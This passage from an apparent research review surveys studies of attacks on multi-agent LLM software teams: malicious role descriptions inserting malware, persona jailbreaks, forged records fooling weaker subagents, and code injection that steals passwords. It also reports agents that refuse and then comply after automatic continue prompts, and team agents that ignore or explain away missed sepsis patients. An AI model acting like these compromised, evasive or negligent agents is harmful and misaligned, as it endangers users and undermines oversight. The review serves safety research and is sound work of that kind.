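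*Shadows in the Code* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, November 2025) is the most direct later test of ChatDev's stages. It combined 40 ordinary software requests, such as one for a body-mass calculator, with 12 malicious behaviors typical of spyware, ransomware and other malware, which gave 480 cases. An attack succeeded if the finished program could carry out the hidden behavior. The paper tested ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse, a framework that recruits agents to suit each task, all running on GPT-4o-mini.

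Wang and colleagues studied two situations. In the first, a malicious user adds the harmful instructions to a request and the agents are honest. In the second, the user is honest and some agents have the harmful instructions in their role descriptions. For the second, they compromised the design, coding and testing agents separately, in pairs and all together.

In ChatDev, compromising only the design stage gave a success rate close to zero, and compromising only the testing stage gave the highest rate of all seven combinations. The 2023 experiments had found the opposite. In MetaGPT and AgentVerse, the coding stage was the most dangerous single stage.

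Compromising every agent was not the most effective attack in any of the three frameworks. In ChatDev, compromising both the coding and testing agents had a lower success rate than compromising the testing agents alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that compromised testing agents may recognize code that is already malicious and hesitate, much as the agents in *PsySafe* seemed to recover once enough dangerous content had built up. They also suggest that agents have trouble pursuing an honest task and a secret one at the same time. Both explanations are plausible, but the success rates alone don't establish either.

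### Why early stages matter in one test and late stages in the other

The 2023 requests were openly harmful, so honest agents in the earlier stages could refuse them before a hostile agent in a later stage had anything to work on.

With a harmless request, the early agents have no reason to refuse. They design and write an ordinary program, and the attack has to get something into it that survives until delivery. Suppose the hostile agents in stage $k$ put the hidden behavior into the work with probability $q_k$, and each honest later stage $j$ leaves it in with probability $s_j$. The chance of success is then

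$$P_k = q_k \prod_{j>k} s_j$$

No checks follow the last stage, so the chance of success there is $q_k$. For the design stage, $q_k$ is small because its agents write no code, and honest programmers and testers must still accept the plan for the attack to succeed. The communication attack on ChatDev also started from harmless requests, and its success rates likewise rise from the executives to the programmer.

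ChatDev's programmer takes part in the testing stage and can change the code there, so compromising testing includes compromising the last agent who edits the product.

The two studies differ in more than the type of request. Wang and colleagues also used a newer model, and their attack text included coding instructions, which are more useful to agents that write code. Running the same attack on the same framework with both kinds of request would show how much of the reversal comes from the request. But the later results already count against a general rule that higher-ranked agents have more influence, since ChatDev's most senior agents had almost none in these tests.

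### Defenses and base models in *Shadows in the Code*

The defense was a set of instructions not to access sensitive data without permission, copy the program into other files or add harmful code. Wang and colleagues added these instructions to the agents' role descriptions to defend against a malicious user, and to the user's request to defend against malicious agents. The rates after defense in the table are the rates without defense minus the reductions they reported. The figures for malicious agents are for the most effective combination of compromised stages.

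| Framework | Malicious user, no defense | Malicious user, defended | Malicious agents, no defense | Malicious agents, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93% | 20% | 71% | 26% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 5% | 84% | 77% |
| AgentVerse | 71% | 22% | 45% | 3% |

When the user was malicious, a protective addition to the agents' roles prevented most of the successful attacks. This lends some support to the 2023 expectation that good values in a team's description would restrain its agents. Protecting a single stage worked almost as well as protecting every agent. The best stage to protect was design in MetaGPT, testing in ChatDev and coding in AgentVerse.

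MetaGPT resisted malicious users best, probably because it passes the user's request only to the first agent, while the other two frameworks show it to the whole team. The same feature may explain why the defense failed against malicious agents in MetaGPT, since a warning in the user's request would not reach the compromised programmer directly. AgentVerse held up best against malicious agents. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its group discussions, which prevent any single agent from controlling a whole stage.

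They also ran the malicious-user attack on ChatDev with 13 different models. Newer models have since replaced all 13. The "rejected" column combines refusals with programs that turned out harmless. The last column is 100 percent minus both rates.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Rejected | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.9% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
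| o3 | 81.1% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.8% | 5.2% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.3% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% | 5.2% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 10.6% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 12.5% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.2% | 7.1% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.9% | 4.8% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 9.6% | 48.1% |

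Wang and colleagues concluded that more advanced models are usually more vulnerable, but the last column suggests that the weaker models were mostly worse at programming rather than more cautious. Llama 3.1 8B rejected fewer than 10 percent of the attacks, but almost half its runs ended in neither a success nor a rejection, presumably because the malicious code didn't work. Among runs that ended in either a success or a rejection, the attack succeeded 93 percent of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 91 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

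GPT-4o judged whether each program was malicious, so these rates depend on its accuracy. It agreed with human evaluators on 86.34 percent of 407 programs, and agreement ranged from 76 to 97 percent across the 12 behaviors. All 407 programs came from ChatDev with a malicious user. ChatDev ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo for this comparison because GPT-4o-mini had produced too few failed attacks for a useful one. GPT-4o's accuracy may be different on the other frameworks and on programs from malicious agents.

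### Roles and harmful personas in 2026

Later work confirms that an agent's place in the team explains only part of the risk. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran one attack on teams with the same network but different role descriptions. The attack worked almost every time with some roles and was largely ineffective with others. In a five-agent software pipeline, *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (2026) found that the decisive factor was whether an instruction appeared to come from an authority. This gives some support to the 2023 idea about rank, though the authority came from the message's wording, not the altered agent's job title. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (September 2026) still listed the effect of the number and position of compromised agents as an open question.

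Most 2026 research on harmful personas concerns single models. In *When Personas Become Harmful*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026) showed that a persona can elicit harmful answers without being openly malicious. They paired controversial topics with personas that hold strong values, such as religious tradition or national security, and had GPT-4.1 revise both until the target, GPT-4o-mini, gave a harmful answer. This worked for 47 percent of the topics from debate websites and 55 percent of those from the news. They counted an answer as harmful if it violated principles such as respect for human rights and diversity, so the harmful answers were mostly demeaning or extreme opinions, which are less serious than working malware.

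The personas also worked on models they were not designed for. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, they raised the average score of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B from 0.03 to 0.62 and that of Google's Gemma 3 12B from 0.08 to 0.65. Retraining on corrected answers lowered the scores to 0.25 and 0.39, but the models then followed their personas less closely. A role filter that looks for malicious wording would miss many such personas, since each expresses a value that a real person might hold.

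Personas can also make models safer. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised a model's refusal rate for jailbreak attempts from 53.2 to 70.9 percent.

*Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern over time than *PsySafe* did. Its role-playing agents rarely broke their ethical rules in the first three turns of a ten-turn conversation but did so much more often after the sixth. However, the attacking agent favored its easier strategies in the first three turns, so some of the increase came from stronger attacks. A conversation in which pressure grows slowly may also never contain enough openly dangerous text to trigger a refusal.

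Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the cause inside three open models. They had each model play up to 275 characters and recorded its internal activity. The characters differed mainly in how far they lay from the helpful assistant that the model plays by default. Pushing a model away from that default made it more willing to take on other identities, and its position along this axis also affected how well persona-based jailbreaks worked. Lu and colleagues concluded that training ties models only loosely to the assistant character.

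They also kept the models' activity within its normal range along the axis, which reduced harmful answers without making the models less capable. A provider could do this on its own servers, where a hostile customer couldn't switch it off as they could a doctor agent. It may work less well on software teams. The engineer, reviewer and analyst roles lie close to the default assistant, so a hostile agent that still sounds like a programmer might stay within the normal range.

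## Later tests of whether teams are less safe than single models

When Tian and colleagues compared a chat model with ChatDev, they changed three things at once. ChatDev put the model in an agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools, stores its history and prompts it to take the next step. It also added six more agents and connected them in a particular order. Any of these changes could have increased harmful output, and later experiments help to separate their effects.

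### The effect of the harness

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that a model's safety training doesn't reliably carry over once the model has tools, memory and autonomy. The studies it cites for this tested single agents, so the effect doesn't depend on teamwork. The survey also found that researchers had paid little attention to messages between agents.

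In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) report the largest jump. They wrote 100 harmful tasks for an agent that controls a web browser and matched each with a similar chatbot request. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o complied with 12 percent of the requests in chat and attempted 74 percent of the tasks as a browser agent. The effect depended heavily on the model. Agents running on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11 and 10 percent of the tasks.

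Giving the chat models tools made little difference, and placing a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the request raised compliance only for Gemini 1.5. Kumar and colleagues suspect that model providers did too little refusal training on agent tasks. In their logs, some agents refused at one step and went ahead at a later one. A harness that keeps prompting after a refusal gives the model more chances to comply, much like the extra steps that Tian and colleagues allowed their teams.

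*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in programming. The study sent openly malicious requests to seven models, first directly and then through OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. With OpenHands, the average attack success rate rose from 31 to 45 percent, a factor of 1.4. Averaging the seven models' individual ratios gives a factor of 1.6, because that method gives more weight to models that started with low rates. In the logs, a model would refuse, receive an automatic prompt to continue, and then reinterpret the task as a harmless demonstration while planning it.

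GPT-4.1 was the exception, as its success rate fell from 34 to 15 percent. It often stopped to ask a question that nobody was there to answer, and so wrote no code. It was probably no more cautious as an agent, since it still agreed to help in about 35 percent of cases. In another harness, SWE-Agent, its success rate on the same requests was 29 percent.

*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also describes web agents as more vulnerable than the models they run on. A fair test of whether teamwork makes a system less safe therefore has to compare a team with a single agent that has a similar harness. The 2023 comparison didn't, so the harness may account for some of ChatDev's additional harm.

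### Faulty agents and reviewers

An added agent can also catch another agent's mistakes. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent in each team unreliable. They either rewrote its role so that it made subtle errors while still doing its job, or inserted errors into its messages. They tested six frameworks on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging text, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

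The faulty agent reduced performance by 5.5 percent in hierarchical teams, 10.5 percent in flat teams (where agents exchange messages as equals), and 23.7 percent in linear teams (where each agent passes its work to the next). Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to a senior agent that sees several versions of the same answer. This suggests that the benefit comes as much from having several agents do the same work as from having a senior agent. In the linear teams, only the faulty agent wrote the code.

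The mix of tasks may also have widened the gap. One of the two linear frameworks and one of the two flat ones did only programming, where faulty agents caused the most damage, while both hierarchical frameworks did all four tasks.

Huang and colleagues then told agents to challenge the messages they received and added an inspector to correct those messages. In the more vulnerable teams, the two measures together recovered up to 96.4 percent of the lost performance. These experiments tested errors rather than harmful compliance. The honest agents had reason to correct bad answers because they were trying to get the right one, but agents that have accepted a harmful request may have no such reason to object.

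Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025), in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, tested a case closer to sabotage. After the coding agent had written a program, an attacker inserted a function meant to steal a password file, either once or every time the agent produced a new version. With GPT-4.1-mini, the function survived in the following shares of programs.

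| Team | Inserted once | Inserted every time |
|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 100% | 100% |
| Coder and tester | 92.5% | 100% |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | 1.4% | 6.7% |

The coder's 100 percent follows from the design, since a coder working alone never sees the altered program. The useful comparison is between the two teams, where the reviewer made a very large difference even though it was told to check for correctness rather than security. The reviewer needed a capable model, though. With Code Llama and Mistral, two small open models, the function got past it about 95 percent of the time.

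Bowers and colleagues also tried adding a dedicated security agent to the coder and tester. It could stop the basic attack completely, but misleading examples hidden in the code raised the attack's success rate from 0 to 72 percent. An honest reviewer can still prevent a lot of damage, even though a hostile reviewer did none in the 2023 ChatDev experiments.

### Five team designs compared with one agent

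*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) compared a single GPT-4o agent with five common team designs. In centralized designs, an orchestrator plans the work and assigns it to subagents, while in decentralized designs, agents pass work to each other.

The tests used four sets of tasks. RedCode contains requests to run harmful code, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) contains ordinary requests with malicious instructions added. SafeArena contains harmful tasks on copies of real websites, and AgentHarm contains harmful requests for agents with tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent or team fully achieved the harmful goal.

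| Design | RedCode | ASB | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5 | 81.5 | 46.0 | 57.3 |
| Magentic-One, centralized | 83.7 | 92.5 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| LangGraph, centralized | 52.8 | 75.6 | 16.8 | 19.0 |
| OpenAI Agents, centralized | 69.8 | 70.7 | not tested | omitted |
| Swarm, decentralized | 73.0 | 99.0 | 15.9 | 65.9 |
| LangGraph, decentralized | 24.5 | 84.0 | 17.6 | 27.6 |

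The omitted figure comes from a row whose published percentages add up to more than 100. The team completed more harmful tasks than the single agent in 7 of the other 18 comparisons and fewer in 11. This is strong evidence against a general rule that teams are less safe.

Some of the lower rates reflect failed attempts rather than caution. On RedCode, the centralized LangGraph team took harmful actions without finishing the task in another 34.9 percent of cases, and the single agent did so in another 9.9 percent. With these attempts included, the team acted harmfully in 88 percent of cases and the single agent in 72 percent. Counted this way, teams were less safe than single agents in 8 of the 18 comparisons and safer in 10.

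Arora and colleagues also traced where each team's defenses failed. On AgentHarm, LangGraph's planner stopped 79 percent of the tasks by itself. Magentic-One had no instruction to halt when its planner refused, so it continued unless subagents refused later, which they did in 52 percent of cases. In other runs, when one subagent refused, an orchestrator gave the job to another.

Magentic-One also gives its subagents one small action at a time, such as clicking a button, which makes the purpose of the whole task hard for them to see. In 66 percent of cases on SafeArena, no agent in the team objected. The team still completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent did. Hiding the purpose from subagents is a plausible weakness, but these results don't show that it made the team less safe overall.

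### Splitting a task into subtasks

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this point in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*. They gave agents that operate a desktop computer 300 tasks with harmless instructions. The danger came from either something on the screen, such as a phishing page, or the result of the task, such as sending someone a document that contained passwords. They counted a task as a failure if the agent caused harm in any of three runs.

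Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed on 73.0 percent of the tasks when it worked alone. In CoAct-1, a framework where an orchestrator writes subtasks and an operator carries them out, it failed on 92.7 percent as the operator with GPT-5 as the orchestrator. With Sonnet in both roles, the overall failure rate was still about 91 percent, calculated from the results for each task category, so pairing Sonnet with a different model doesn't explain the increase.

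The step limits differed, as they had in 2023. Sonnet alone could take 15 steps, while the team could take up to 25, divided equally among five subtasks. Some of the increase may therefore come from the team having more steps in which to reach the harmful action.

A second experiment avoids much of this problem because it used Sonnet alone. Ding and colleagues chose 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused by itself but the team had consistently carried out. They gave Sonnet either the user's original instruction or the orchestrator's full list of subtasks. Sonnet failed on 12 of the 43 tasks with the original instruction and on 34 with the list. When they asked Sonnet to work out the user's aim from the list and then used its answer as the instruction, it failed on 37.

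The experiment exaggerates this effect because it used the tasks on which the team had done worst. But it shows that splitting up a task can remove the information a model needs to recognize danger, even when only one agent does the work. An honest orchestrator can therefore accidentally hide harm, which Tian and colleagues suspected hostile agents of doing on purpose.

The size of the subtasks also affected how often the orchestrator refused. In a test on 80 tasks with a fixed total of 20 steps, it refused 5 tasks when each subtask could take only two steps. It refused 15 when it had to hand over the whole job at once, probably because it then had to describe the entire plan. The operator refused one or two tasks in either case.

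### Delegating to a weaker model

In the 2023 teams, all the agents ran on the same model. Commercial products now often give routine work to a cheaper model. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this arrangement in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked about 180 fictional facts documented in a folder of records, and planted forged records alongside the real ones. A careful reader could notice that the forgeries were older than the records they supposedly corrected and lacked a line that every real record had.

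The main agents were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, and the weaker subagents were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-terra. The table shows how many of the 180 answers were wrong because of the forgery.

| Product and type of forgery | Main agent alone | Weaker model alone | Main agent with weaker subagent | Main agent with equal subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
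| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

The errors appeared when a weaker model did the reading. Delegating to an equally strong model added almost none, so the number of agents was not the cause. Wang and Mannby conclude that a system's safety tends toward that of its weakest agent, although in the second row the team did much better than the weaker model alone.

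The effect appears only when the main agent, working alone, would have noticed the forgery. A forged correction notice fooled Codex's main agent 172 times out of 180 when it worked alone, so delegation could add few errors. The attack also failed in a code repository, where checking the original was easy. The researchers forced the main agents to delegate, by removing Claude Code's file tools and by instructing Codex to do so. In ordinary use, a main agent could also read the files itself. The test measured wrong answers, so it doesn't show that delegation makes agents more willing to help with harmful requests.

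Part of the problem is that warnings get lost before they reach the main agent. With several forgeries together, Opus 5 mentioned the missing line in all 180 runs when it read the records itself, while Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180. The main agent gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 runs where the report omitted the warning and in 21 of the 96 where the report included it. In the test with the false expert note, omitting the warning made no clear difference to the error rate.

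Simple precautions prevented most errors in a smaller test of 40 runs per condition. The team made 15 errors without them, 3 when the subagent had to quote the original record, 1 when a verifier was told only that the records might be unreliable, and none when the main agent read the original itself.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Teams can become less safe without an attacker or a weaker member. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split the project into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders shared a folder of files but could not message each other.

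One project was a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half of the cases. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to favor.

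The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The models ranked differently on a second project, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's safety as a single agent, or in one kind of team project, therefore poorly predicts its safety in another kind.

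Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and so noticed fewer missed patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across the five models, the single agent led by an average of 24 points. The lead shrank to 4 points when comparing runs that matched on whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

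This analysis is correlational. The model that labeled the agents' behavior had access to each run's final score, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation from the logs. On the recommender, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work, and to appoint one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. On the recommender task, it closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. The safety lead alone was the next best remedy on the sepsis task. The specification alone helped modestly and inconsistently, apparently by making the coders more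 cautious rather than making them test more.

A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview but was unreliable overall. Reviews by dedicated reviewers, other coders or the manager did not reliably help either, even with instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety also did not close the gap.

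The weak results for review seem to conflict with those of Bowers and colleagues, whose reviewer stopped nearly every attack. This may be because the problems were visible in different places. A password-stealing function is easy to spot in the file that contains it, but a program that misses sepsis patients may look fine until someone runs all the parts together. A safety lead is assigned to run the whole program and has the authority to fix any problems found.

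Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some with unethical requests such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's, and also adding a safety document raised them further. The gaps were smaller with most of the newer Claude models.
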